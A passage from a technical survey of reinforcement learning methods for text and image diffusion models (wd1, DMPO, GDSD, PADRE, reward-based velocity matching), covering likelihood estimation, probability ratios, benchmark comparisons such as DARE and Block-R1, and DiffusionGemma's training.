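The old policy's probability cancels, so the weight depends only on the advantage, and the total weight of the sampled answers can replace $Z$. Only the current policy's log-likelihood still has to be estimated. wd1 estimates it with the one-pass method from *d1*, which predicts every token from a fully masked answer.

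Reward-weighted regression, which DDPO outperformed on images, has a similar form. In both cases all the weights are positive, so training raises the probability of every sampled answer, including the bad ones. wd1 therefore adds a second set of weights that favours bad answers, and subtracts it:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i (w_i^+ - w_i^-)\log p_\theta(x_i), \qquad w_i^{+} = \frac{e^{A_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{A_j/\lambda}}, \quad w_i^{-} = \frac{e^{-A_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{-A_j/\lambda}}$$

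The table shows the weights for two groups of four answers with $\lambda = 1$. The advantage is the reward minus the group's average.

| Group | Answer | Advantage | $w^+$ | $w^-$ | Net weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct, three wrong | correct | 0.75 | 0.475 | 0.109 | +0.366 |
| | each wrong one | −0.25 | 0.175 | 0.297 | −0.122 |
| All wrong | each | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

With $w^+$ alone, training would reinforce all four answers in the second group, although every one of them is wrong. (The implementation adds up the weights over all groups in a batch, so they cancel only approximately there.)

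The net weights in the first group are close to 0.375 and −0.125, which are half the advantages. So for small advantages, wd1 is almost the same as a plain policy gradient with a group baseline. Tang and colleagues attribute its fast learning to the exponential weights. But if rewards are only 0 or 1, the exponential can't change the relative weights of correct and wrong answers within a group, because the net weights must add up to zero. It can only make some groups count more than others. Their explanation is more plausible when rewards have several levels.

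### What wd1 gains

To make eight updates on a batch, diffu-GRPO has to estimate each answer's likelihood ten times, including once for the old policy and once for the reference model. wd1 needs only eight estimates, which reduced the time for a training step from 103.5 to 81.2 seconds on four NVIDIA A100 GPUs.

With 256-token answers, wd1 raised LLaDA's accuracy on Countdown from 19.5% to 51.2%, compared with 27.0% for diffu-GRPO. The two methods were level on GSM8K and MATH500. On Sudoku, diffu-GRPO reached 16.1%, while wd1 scored 25.2% after 5,000 training steps and 76.4% after 12,500.

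The negative weights turned out to be essential. Without them, accuracy on GSM8K was 65.7%, well below the 76.7% of the model before training.

An extension called wd1++ also trains on the drafts that the model predicts at each denoising step, as MDPO does. It reached 84.5% on GSM8K and 44.2% on MATH500 after only 20 training steps. The drafts may explain only a small part of this, because ordinary wd1 scored 82.7% and 43.6% when it, like wd1++, updated all of the model's parameters. The main experiments trained only a small set of added parameters.

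Tang and colleagues also prove that an error in the estimated log-likelihood changes wd1's objective only in proportion to the error, but can change diffu-GRPO's exponentially. The proof leaves out clipping, which removes some of the largest errors in practice. It also covers only the objective's value, whereas training uses its gradient. The one-pass estimate makes that gradient somewhat inaccurate, and removing the ratio doesn't correct the inaccuracy.

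### Bad answers and repeated updates

In the derivation, $\lambda$ keeps the target close to the old policy. This works for the positive weights, because their loss is smallest when the current policy equals the target. But the loss for a wrong answer in the table is $0.122 \log p_\theta(x)$, which falls without bound as the answer's probability approaches zero.

PPO would stop lowering a bad token's probability once its ratio fell below 0.8. PPO's gradient also shrinks with the ratio, whereas wd1's doesn't. How far wd1 moves on one batch therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of updates. Reusing answers for much longer than eight updates would keep lowering the probability of answers that the policy had already stopped giving. Tian and colleagues traced the collapse of chat models trained on old rollouts to answers with negative advantages, so this is a realistic risk, although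 the wd1 experiments don't test it directly.

### A target that stays in place

wd1's target moves with every batch, because it is defined relative to the latest old policy. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization*, use the optimum relative to the frozen reference model instead. Their method, distribution matching policy optimisation (DMPO), weights each answer by

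$$w(x) \;\propto\; e^{R(x)/\beta}\;\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x;\sigma)}{p_{\text{old}}(x;\sigma)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the order in which the sampler filled the positions. For a known order with one token at a time, both probabilities are exact products of token probabilities. Neither depends on the current parameters, so the weight stays the same through all the updates on a batch.

The weight also depends on how much training has already changed an answer's probability. If an answer's reward contributes a factor of $e^2$, but the old policy is already $e^2$ times as likely to give that answer as the reference model is, the two factors cancel. The answer then gets the same weight as one with no reward and an unchanged probability.

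DMPO, like wd1, minimises the divergence from the target to the policy. PPO with a KL penalty minimises it in the other direction, which allows the policy to settle on one kind of good answer and ignore others. DMPO's direction heavily penalises the policy for leaving out any good answer. Zhu and colleagues expect this to preserve variety, but their benchmark scores measure accuracy and so can't confirm it.

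DMPO's loss multiplies the weight by the current policy's ELBO, so it still relies on a bound. This is fairly safe while all the weights are positive, but a Sudoku model trained on small groups didn't improve with only positive weights. Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline from the weights, which brings back the problem that lowering a bad answer's ELBO may not lower its likelihood.

They propose several baselines. One gives every answer the same value, and another uses the negative rewards in the same way as wd1. A third subtracts the current policy's weights from the target weights. In a group with one correct answer and no earlier progress, the correct answer's target share is 0.475 for $\beta = 1$, while its share under an unchanged policy is 0.25. The net weight starts at 0.225 and falls to zero once the policy's share reaches 0.475, so training automatically stops raising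 that share. However, computing the policy's share for this baseline requires the ratio $p_\theta/p_{\text{old}}$, estimated with the ELBO.

DMPO's training stayed largely stable with up to 24 updates on the same answers, and it needed a third to half as many rollouts as diffu-GRPO. Because it trains on finished answers, the rollouts can come from any sampler. With a faster one, DMPO matched the reward of *d1* using 31% of the computation. On 256-token answers, it raised LLaDA's accuracy on Countdown from 14.5% to 80.9%, but on GSM8K only from 79.8% to 82.4%. Training with fixed weights worked well on old answers in the four tasks tested, but the weights can't make up for good answers missing from a batch.

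### The advantage as a target for the log-ratio

The formula for the optimum can also serve as a target for each answer. Taking its logarithm gives

$$\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)} = \frac{A(x)}{\lambda} - \log Z$$

The advantage then determines both how far and in which direction an answer's log-probability should move. *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models*, by Yu, Xu and colleagues, applies this idea to the log-ratio between the current policy and the reference model. Its method, relative score policy optimisation (RSPO), estimates this log-ratio and updates the policy according to the gap between the estimate and the target. For example, if the target is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.2, the gap is 0.3. If the estimate is 0.6, the answer's log-probability has already moved too far.

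RSPO keeps the ratio, and its estimate is still noisy, but it prevents a high reward from raising the probability of an answer that has already reached its target. Yu and colleagues report especially strong gains on planning tasks and competitive results on mathematics.

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GDSD*, apply the idea to the network's predictions for partly masked answers. Guided denoiser self-distillation (GDSD) treats the old model, adjusted by the advantage, as a teacher for the current one. In its simpler version, the loss is

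$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(x \mid z_t)}{p_{\text{old}}(x \mid z_t)} - \psi A(x)\right)^2 + \beta\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(x \mid z_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid z_t)}\right)^2\right]$$

where $z_t$ is the answer with random tokens hidden, $p(x \mid z_t)$ is the product of the network's probabilities for the true tokens, and $\psi$ sets the strength of the reward. The first term limits changes in both directions. For a bad answer with $\psi A = -1$, training lowers the log-probability by 1 and then stops, whereas wd1 would continue. This makes GDSD better suited to repeated updates, at the cost of running the old model on every masked text.

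The network gives these probabilities directly, so GDSD doesn't need to treat the ELBO as a likelihood. But at the start of a batch the current and old models are the same, so the gradient of the first term is $-2\psi A\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x \mid z_t)$. Averaged over random masks, this is a policy gradient on the ELBO without the factor $1/t$. GDSD differs from ELBO methods only in later updates, when the change already made to the model reduces the gradient.

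When several tokens are hidden, the network predicts them independently, so it can't fully copy a teacher that favours some combinations of tokens over others.

The loss above leaves out a normalising constant. A second version removes the constant more carefully by subtracting, at each position, the average log-probability over the vocabulary. The table gives LLaDA's accuracy, averaged over three answer lengths. It includes ESPO, the ELBO method that uses one ratio per answer, for comparison. Many of the scores for earlier methods come from other papers.

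| Training | Sudoku | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 18.7 | 75.9 | 37.0 |
| wd1 | 53.9 | 48.3 | 80.1 | 36.9 |
| DMPO | 25.8 | 77.0 | 80.8 | 37.0 |
| ESPO | 86.0 | 81.0 | 82.4 | 39.5 |
| GDSD | 89.4 | 83.1 | 85.4 | 40.6 |
| GDSD, with averages subtracted | 91.0 | 80.4 | 84.0 | 40.1 |

Leaving out the ratio doesn't guarantee better results, since ESPO uses one and scored higher than wd1 and DMPO on all four tasks. On Sudoku with Dream, wd1 scored only 33.0%, compared with 61.7% for diffu-GRPO. Subtracting averages in GDSD matters much more for Dream than for LLaDA. With Dream, it raised GDSD's score from 81.3% to 91.4% on Sudoku and from 67.5% to 83.5% on Countdown.

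### Predicting each token from all the others

Shankar (2026), in *PADRE*, replaces the likelihood with the pseudo-likelihood, a quantity that the statistician Julian Besag introduced in 1975. It multiplies the probability of each token given all the other tokens:

$$\text{PL}(x) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} p_\theta(x^\ell \mid x^{-\ell})$$

Here $x^{-\ell}$ is the answer without the token at position $\ell$. A masked diffusion model can predict one hidden token directly, without summing over the orders in which tokens could be filled in. The pseudo-likelihood isn't the probability of the answer, but two distributions that give every possible answer a positive probability are identical if they agree on all these conditional probabilities. A policy that matches the conditionals of the RLHF optimum has therefore reached that optimum.

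The theorem helps little when some combinations are almost impossible. Suppose the mixed pairs "New Angeles" and "Los York" each have a probability of one in a million. If the probability of "New York" rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the probability of "York" after "New" changes only in the seventh decimal place. The conditionals differ, but by so little that the model's preference between the cities would hardly affect training. Complementary masks have the same problem when they separate the two words.

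PADRE also keeps a clipped ratio in practice. The ratio compares each conditional probability under the current policy with its value under the reference model, and a KL penalty applies to the same conditionals. This directly limits how far the policy moves from the starting model, so a good token stops contributing once its probability has moved far enough from its starting value, even if that took many batches. The published algorithm makes one update per batch, so it avoids training on old answers but has to generate new ones for every update.

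Computing all the conditionals exactly takes one pass per token. Shankar proposes versions that need less compute, which append a row of masks to the finished answer and restrict what each mask can attend to. One version follows the order in which the sampler filled the tokens, much like AnyOrder in *d2*. These versions only approximate the conditionals that the theorem requires.

In a small test on LLaDA, PADRE's estimated conditionals had a KL divergence of about 1 or less from the true ones. The one-pass estimate from *d1* had a divergence of 2.87 on GSM8K and 3.15 on MATH500. The two methods estimate different quantities, so PADRE's smaller error doesn't mean it approximates the answer's likelihood better.

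After training with PADRE, LLaDA scored 87.3% on GSM8K and 42.4% on MATH500, compared with published results of 82.1% and 40.2% for *d1*. PADRE's scores fell to 85.6% and 40.9% without randomly hidden prompt tokens. Shankar didn't test puzzles and suspects that the approximations could work worse on them.

### Rewards in the ordinary image loss

For image models, the usual training loss offers a direct way to avoid the ratio. A flow model learns to predict the velocity $v_{\text{tgt}} = x_1 - x_0$ that leads from a picture $x_0$ to noise $x_1$. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, generate pictures with any sampler, score them, add fresh noise, and train on

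$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[w\,\|v_\theta - v_{\text{tgt}}\|^2 + \beta(w)\,\|v_\theta - v_{\text{anc}}\|^2\Big]$$

The weight $w$ is positive for good pictures and negative for bad ones. The second term keeps the prediction near an anchor $v_{\text{anc}}$, such as the prediction of the original model. The method is called reward-based velocity matching (RVM).

DiffusionNFT, an earlier method, is a special case of this loss. It gives each picture a reward $r$ between 0 and 1 and trains two predictions on opposite sides of the anchor:

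$$r\,\|v^+ - v_{\text{tgt}}\|^2 + (1-r)\,\|v^- - v_{\text{tgt}}\|^2, \qquad v^{\pm} = v_{\text{anc}} \pm b\,(v_\theta - v_{\text{anc}})$$

Here $b$ is a strength setting, and the anchor comes from a moving average of earlier versions of the model. Training moves $v^+$ towards the velocity for a good picture and $v^-$ towards the velocity for a bad one. Moving $v^-$ this way moves $v_\theta$ to the other side of the anchor.

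Choi and colleagues show that expanding the squares gives the RVM loss with $w = 2r - 1$ and $\beta(w) = b - w$, apart from a constant factor. For a single picture, the best prediction is then

$$v_\theta = v_{\text{anc}} + \frac{2r-1}{b}\,(v_{\text{tgt}} - v_{\text{anc}})$$

With an anchor of 1.0, a target of 1.4 and $b = 1$, the best prediction is 1.4 for a reward of 1, 1.0 for a reward of 0.5, and 0.6 for a reward of 0. In DiffusionNFT, a bad picture pushes the model only a fixed distance from the anchor, a limit that wd1 lacks. The anchor changes only gradually during training.

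Whether the loss for each picture has a minimum depends on how the anchor term is set. In DiffusionNFT, the two coefficients always add up to $b$, so there is a minimum. With a constant $\beta = 0.5$ and a weight of −1, they add up to −0.5, and the loss for that picture alone would decrease without limit as the prediction moved away. Good pictures in the same batch can offset this because the same model parameters produce the predictions for every picture.

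Like GDSD, RVM is closely connected to the ELBO, which for flow models is the negative of a weighted velocity loss. When the rollouts come from the current model, every probability ratio is 1, and an ELBO policy gradient with a penalty for moving away from the reference model becomes a version of RVM. The methods differ when training reuses pictures, because the ELBO method multiplies each reward by an estimated ratio and RVM doesn't. RVM therefore avoids the noise in that estimate, but it doesn't correct for pictures that the current model would now produce less often.

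These losses have a less noisy target than DDPO and Flow-GRPO, which train on denoising steps and so pull the model towards the noisy next state the sampler drew. RVM trains the model towards the finished image and doesn't have to store the steps in between.

Choi and colleagues tested RVM on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and on two video models. On the 1.3-billion-parameter video model Wan2.1, it had the highest overall score of the methods compared on VBench, a set of video quality measures. Its estimated training compute was also much lower than that of methods that train on denoising steps. On the whole, it matched or exceeded DiffusionNFT. Changing the loss doesn't prevent a model from exploiting the reward, however. Nearly motionless videos tended to score higher on rewards for visual quality and human preference, so the researchers added a reward for motion, which improved both movement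 and the overall score.

### Rounding errors in the old probabilities

A probability ratio can be wrong even when its formula is exact. In *Outcome-Routed Distillation and Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models*, Lu, Zhu and Clark (2026) found that replaying the same diffusion computation in DiffusionGemma shifted log-probabilities by about 0.1 nat. They ran the model in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two to three significant digits.

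A shift of that size in one token's log-probability changes its ratio from 1 to 1.105 before any training, more than halfway to PPO's usual upper limit of 1.2. GSPO's upper limit is 1.0004, which an average shift of 0.0004 nats per token in one direction would reach. DiffusionGemma is a mixture of experts, so small rounding differences may also send a token through different subnetworks, as Zheng and colleagues saw after updates to Qwen3.

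Lu and colleagues therefore ruled out objectives with a ratio and used REINFORCE on groups of eight answers. They didn't run a version with a ratio for comparison, so their measurement doesn't show how much harm the drift would have done. They did use a variant of GDSD to prepare two of the teacher models. GDSD also needs the old model's predictions, but its loss uses a difference without exponentiating it, so a shift of 0.1 would cause only a small error.

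Training first distilled the teachers into one model. Reinforcement learning then used only the groups that contained both successes and failures. If all eight answers failed but a teacher succeeded, the model learned from the teacher instead. One version added a KL penalty towards the distilled model, adjusted at every step so that its gradient was a tenth the size of the main one. The table shows accuracy with 24 denoising steps:

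| Training | Tool-calling | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 65.6 |
| Distillation | 70.2 | 72.5 |
| Reinforcement learning after distillation | 88.6 | 69.7 |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| The same, with distillation only for mathematics | 86.6 | 70.4 |

REINFORCE without a ratio remained usable on a 26-billion-parameter model for 240 training steps. It greatly improved tool-calling, the ability to call outside software correctly, but lowered accuracy in mathematics. The KL penalty had little effect on this drop in accuracy, and made it slightly larger with 48 denoising steps.

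The penalty may have helped more with general knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, the version trained without the penalty scored 0.7 points below the original model when using written-out reasoning, and the version trained with the penalty scored 0.3 points above it. The version with the penalty also had no access to the teachers for mathematics and tool-calling, which may explain part of the difference.

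Repeating the last version in the table with a different random seed gave a similar gain in tool-calling, but the mathematics scores differed by 2.1 to 2.5 points between runs. Many differences between methods on mathematics benchmarks are no larger than this, and most come from a single training run.

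## What comparisons show, and what released models use

Most published scores for text diffusion come from the developers of a new method, and each paper uses its own training data, sampler settings and choice of checkpoint. Yang and colleagues built DARE partly to remove these differences. They ran several of the competing methods in one codebase, on the same base models, and found that no method was best overall.

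### Six methods in one codebase

Each run sampled eight answers per prompt, generated text in blocks of 32 tokens and, by default, had no KL penalty. Methods that estimate a likelihood from random masks used 16 masks per answer. The mathematics runs used the GSM8K and MATH training problems, with answers of up to 512 tokens, and the puzzle runs used Countdown and Sudoku, with answers of up to 256 tokens. Both made one pass through the data. The programming runs used 16,000 problems of medium difficulty.

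The table compares the results of several methods on LLaDA's 8-billion-parameter instruction model. The d1 method uses one-pass token probabilities, coupled-GRPO uses paired masks, and CJ-GRPO follows the denoising trajectory. SPG and BGPO use bounds on the likelihood, and VRPO is a form of DPO.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 34.6 | 46.9 | 37.9 | 16.8 | 26.2 |
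| d1 | 83.7 | 40.6 | 47.6 | 39.1 | 10.7 | 31.8 |
| coupled-GRPO | 85.3 | 41.0 | 45.1 | 38.1 | 77.9 | 21.3 |
| CJ-GRPO | 85.6 | 39.2 | 45.1 | 40.9 | 65.2 | 25.0 |
| SPG | 83.5 | 40.6 | 48.8 | 41.9 | 10.1 | 27.9 |
| BGPO | 82.3 | 40.0 | 45.1 | 40.3 | 10.0 | 42.6 |
| VRPO | 81.9 | 35.8 | 52.4 | 42.8 | 21.5 | 29.0 |

All six methods improved GSM8K scores by 5 to 9 points. Their ranking on the puzzles depended on the task, with Coupled-GRPO far ahead on Countdown but lowest on Sudoku, where it scored below the untrained model. BGPO was best on Sudoku and last on Countdown. Three methods scored below the untrained model on HumanEval, but only by three problems out of 164.

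VRPO's first place in programming probably doesn't come from a comparable training run. Its two programming scores are identical to those Ma and colleagues list for LLaDA 1.5, which VRPO's developers trained on 350,000 preference pairs. If Yang and colleagues tested that model instead of training a new one, VRPO used different data from the other methods, and much more of it.

The order changed again with Dream, the 7-billion-parameter model. Coupled-GRPO had the best MATH score with LLaDA, but it raised Dream's score by less than a point, from 39.6% to 40.4%, while d1 raised it by ten points. SPG lowered Dream's GSM8K score from 77.2% to 59.4% and its HumanEval score from 57.9% to 17.7%. CJ-GRPO was best on both mathematics benchmarks, with 85.7% on GSM8K and 50.7% on MATH.

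### Why three methods failed on Countdown

The Countdown results contradict earlier papers. In the table below, the published scores for d1, SPG and BGPO are their developers' own best results, as collected by Ma and colleagues. The coupled-GRPO range comes from the GDPO experiments.

| Method | Published | DARE |
|---|---|---|
| BGPO | 87.5 | 10.0 |
| SPG | 71.5 | 10.1 |
| d1 | 42.2 | 10.7 |
| coupled-GRPO | 34 to 48 | 77.9 |

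The training curves show that the three low scores come from runs that became unstable and then got sharply worse. Yang and colleagues attribute this instability mainly to noise in ELBO estimates, which increases with fewer masks. That can't be the whole explanation, because BGPO reached 87.5% on Countdown in its developers' own experiments, also with 16 masks, and d1, which doesn't estimate an ELBO from random answer masks, failed in the same way.

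The choice of checkpoint is probably one factor. Many papers report the best checkpoint of a run, which hides any later collapse. Yang and colleagues don't say which checkpoint they used, but a score of 10% is worse than no training, so it probably comes from the end of the run. For d1, whose original objective includes a KL penalty, leaving out the penalty may also have contributed.

A developer who saves checkpoints and tests them regularly could still get a good model from an unstable run, but one who plans a single long run has more reason to prefer a stable method, even if its best score is lower. Yang and colleagues recommend coupled-GRPO and CJ-GRPO as the best compromise between accuracy and stability. Three of them developed CJ-GRPO, so the comparison isn't fully independent.

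### What equal settings leave open

When every method is run on the same model, data and tests, these can't explain the differences in score. But the same settings aren't equally good for every method. *Break the Block* (2026), a paper on varying the block size, lists the learning rates that the original papers recommend, which are 0.000003 for d1 and wd1 but 0.0000003 for GDPO. Any shared learning rate would be at least about three times higher or lower than one of these recommendations, which matters unless the methods tolerate a wide range.

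Methods trained on equal data can also use different amounts of computation. A method with 16 masks runs the network 16 times to estimate the likelihood of one answer, while d1 runs it once. Training for a single pass through the data also favours methods that learn quickly. On Sudoku, wd1 made most of its progress late in training, which an early comparison would have missed.

The settings used to generate text can matter as much as the training. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues ran the untrained models with the best answer length, block length and number of denoising steps for each benchmark. LLaDA then scored 41.1% on MATH, slightly more than any of the trained versions in the main comparison. Dream scored 78% on HumanEval, compared with 61.6% for the best trained version. The trained models might also improve with better settings, but they may have partly learned to cope with settings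 that didn't suit them.

Each score also appears without error bars or repeated runs. On HumanEval, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 4 points from the choice of problems alone, which is larger than most of the differences between methods. The six GSM8K scores for LLaDA are within 4 points of one another, and Lu, Zhu and Clark saw mathematics scores differ by more than 2 points between two runs of the same method. The evidence that training helps on GSM8K is much stronger than the evidence that any one method is best.

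### Block size and the mix of tasks

A later benchmark shows how much results can vary with a single algorithm. Jiang, Qiu and Huang (2026), in *Block-R1*, put seven algorithms into one pipeline and used StableDRL for their main experiments because it performed strongly. StableDRL uses one ratio per answer and clips it unconditionally, so it also limits the ratio where PPO's minimum wouldn't, such as when a bad answer seems to have become much more probable. This helps when the ratio is a noisy estimate, because one large error could otherwise dominate the update.

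They trained LLaDA either on one task at a time or on six tasks together. The table shows the best checkpoint's accuracy on three of them:

| Training | Countdown | GSM8K | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8 | 76.2 | 7.8 |
| Only the task in the column | 59.0 | 81.4 | 25.4 |
| Six tasks, blocks of 32 tokens | 30.1 | 57.2 | 9.8 |
| Six tasks, a block size for each problem | 62.1 | 80.7 | 27.0 |

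Training on a mix of the tasks with a fixed block size removed much of the benefit, and it left the model 19 points worse on GSM8K than before training. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the tasks working best with different block sizes. Small blocks tend to work better for Countdown, while larger ones more often work better for Sudoku and another logic puzzle. When two tasks were trained together, accuracy generally fell more if their best block sizes differed more.

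The researchers compared a stronger model, the 16-billion-parameter LLaDA2.0-mini, with the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA base model at every candidate block size. For each problem, they chose the size at which the stronger model's lead was largest, assuming that the weaker model had most to learn there. The same procedure removed problems that were too easy or too hard, so part of the gain may come from better training data.

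These results make the DARE rankings harder to generalise. DARE used blocks of 32 tokens throughout, and a method that does badly on Countdown at that size might do better with smaller blocks. The choice of tasks and block sizes moved StableDRL's Countdown score from 30% to 62%, a larger difference than many papers report between algorithms.

The base model can make an even bigger difference. Ma and colleagues list StableDRL at 92.4% on GSM8K and 79.2% on MATH500, far above the scores of most methods trained on LLaDA. StableDRL's developers also used SDAR, a block diffusion family, and these scores probably come from an SDAR model. In DARE's tests, the 8-billion-parameter SDAR model scored 91.4% on GSM8K and 78.4% on MATH without StableDRL training. The two evaluations may differ in detail, but most of the apparent lead seems to come from the starting model.

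### Rewards and faster sampling in DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma is the clearest example of reinforcement learning in a large released text diffusion model. Google DeepMind began with the finished version of Gemma 4 and used supervised training to teach it to denoise blocks of text. The resulting model worked well with many denoising steps but badly with few, and it often fell into loops when limited to 48 steps per block. On one physics question, it derived the right answer, checked it several times, and then wrote closing brackets until it reached the length limit.

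The next stage combines reinforcement learning with sampler distillation, which trains a model to produce in a few steps what it previously produced in many. The current model acts as its own teacher:

1. It generates answers with a high limit on the number of steps, which gives better quality.
2. A reward function scores the answers.
3. A joint objective uses the trajectories to raise the reward and to train the model to reach similar outputs in fewer steps. A single gradient update serves both aims.

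Google DeepMind doesn't give a formula for the joint objective, and its description of this stage doesn't mention a probability ratio, clipping or a KL penalty, so we can't tell whether the method is a form of PPO. The rounding errors that Lu, Zhu and Clark measured in the released model would be a reason to avoid ratios, but they don't show how Google DeepMind trained it.

The rewards are also only partly public. The training prompts come from an adapted version of Gemma 4's reinforcement learning data, and they target helpfulness, mathematics, programming and instruction following. Automatic checks can cover most mathematics and programming. Helpfulness usually requires a learned reward model, but the description doesn't specify one.

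Training also speeds up the teacher. Generation stops early when the average entropy of the predictions falls below a threshold and the most likely tokens stay the same for two steps in a row. As the model becomes more confident, it meets these conditions sooner, so it trains on shorter trajectories. Google DeepMind found it worthwhile to continue training after the reward had stopped rising, because the model was still getting faster.

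Over the whole stage, the average score on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) and LiveCodeBench rose by 10 points, and the number of tokens generated per forward pass rose from 5 to almost 20. Answers became nearly half as long, whereas reinforcement learning often makes an autoregressive model's reasoning longer. Google DeepMind notes that shorter reasoning saves time but can be less accurate.

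These comparisons cover the model before and after the entire stage, but include no version trained only on rewards or only by distillation. The rewards probably explain much of the gain in accuracy, since distillation alone mainly teaches a model to match a slower version of itself. The gain in speed is harder to attribute, because both parts can make the model more confident.

The finished DiffusionGemma is still less accurate than Gemma 4, the model it started from. On the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, DiffusionGemma scores 69.1% and Gemma 4 scores 88.3%. DiffusionGemma scores 84.2% when it generates one token at a time, so much of the loss on this test comes from generating in parallel rather than from lost ability.

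### Other released models

Some text diffusion models have no reinforcement learning stage. The original LLaDA had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and iLLaDA, another released model, also omits reinforcement learning. The table summarises what several models learned from after supervised training. TraDo is the family of models trained with TraceRL.

| Model | Method | Source of the reward or preference |
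|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, iLLaDA | none | none |
| LLaDA 1.5 | VRPO | fixed set of preference pairs |
| DiffuCoder | coupled-GRPO | program tests |
| TraDo | TraceRL | automatic checks |
| MMaDA | UniGRPO | automatic checks for mathematics; a learned preference score and prompt matching for images |
| DiffusionGemma | rewards with sampler distillation | rewards for helpfulness, mathematics, programming and instructions, not described in detail |

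LLaDA2.1 also has a reinforcement learning stage, which uses EBPO, a block-level ELBO method. According to Yang and colleagues, the original code for both EBPO and VRPO is closed, so outside researchers can't check those training runs directly. They can run DARE's reimplementations, but these may differ from the originals in details that affect stability.

### How much of the evidence concerns human preference

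Research on text diffusion has mostly used rewards that don't come from human preferences. Ma and colleagues list 30 methods and frameworks up to August 2026 and place only two under human preference. Almost all the others target mathematics, programming, puzzles or reasoning more generally, where a program can usually check the answer.

The two exceptions are LLaDA 1.5, which uses preference pairs, and ELBO-KTO, which needs only separate answers marked as liked or disliked, which are easier to collect than pairs. Ma and colleagues classify both as off-policy, meaning that they learn from answers the current model didn't write. Neither follows the original RLHF procedure, in which the policy writes new answers and a reward model scores them.

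Published runs of that procedure on text diffusion models are rare, if any exist. MMaDA comes close, because it trained a masked diffusion model on its own outputs with a learned model of human preferences, but it used that reward for images. DiffusionGemma may have used a learned reward for helpfulness, but it also inherited whatever preference training Gemma 4 had received, so its results can't show how well a text diffusion model learns preferences from scratch. The evidence for image diffusion is more direct, since DPOK and Flow-GRPO trained models on their own images with rewards learned from human choices.

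DARE's comparison without a KL penalty is reasonable for puzzles such as Countdown, because an automatic check of the answer stays accurate however far the policy moves from its starting point. A learned reward becomes less accurate as the policy moves away, so the method that raises the score fastest might also be the first to over-optimise it.

Noisy likelihood estimates could also make it harder to tell how far a text diffusion model has moved from its reference model. In a chat model, developers can measure the KL divergence from the reference model using exact token probabilities, and stop training or strengthen the penalty when it grows too large. For a text diffusion model, they can usually only estimate that divergence, and one-pass estimates can miss real changes. Developers who train on a learned reward would therefore need to judge the outputs themselves more often, because neither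 the reward nor the estimated divergence would reliably show that quality was falling.
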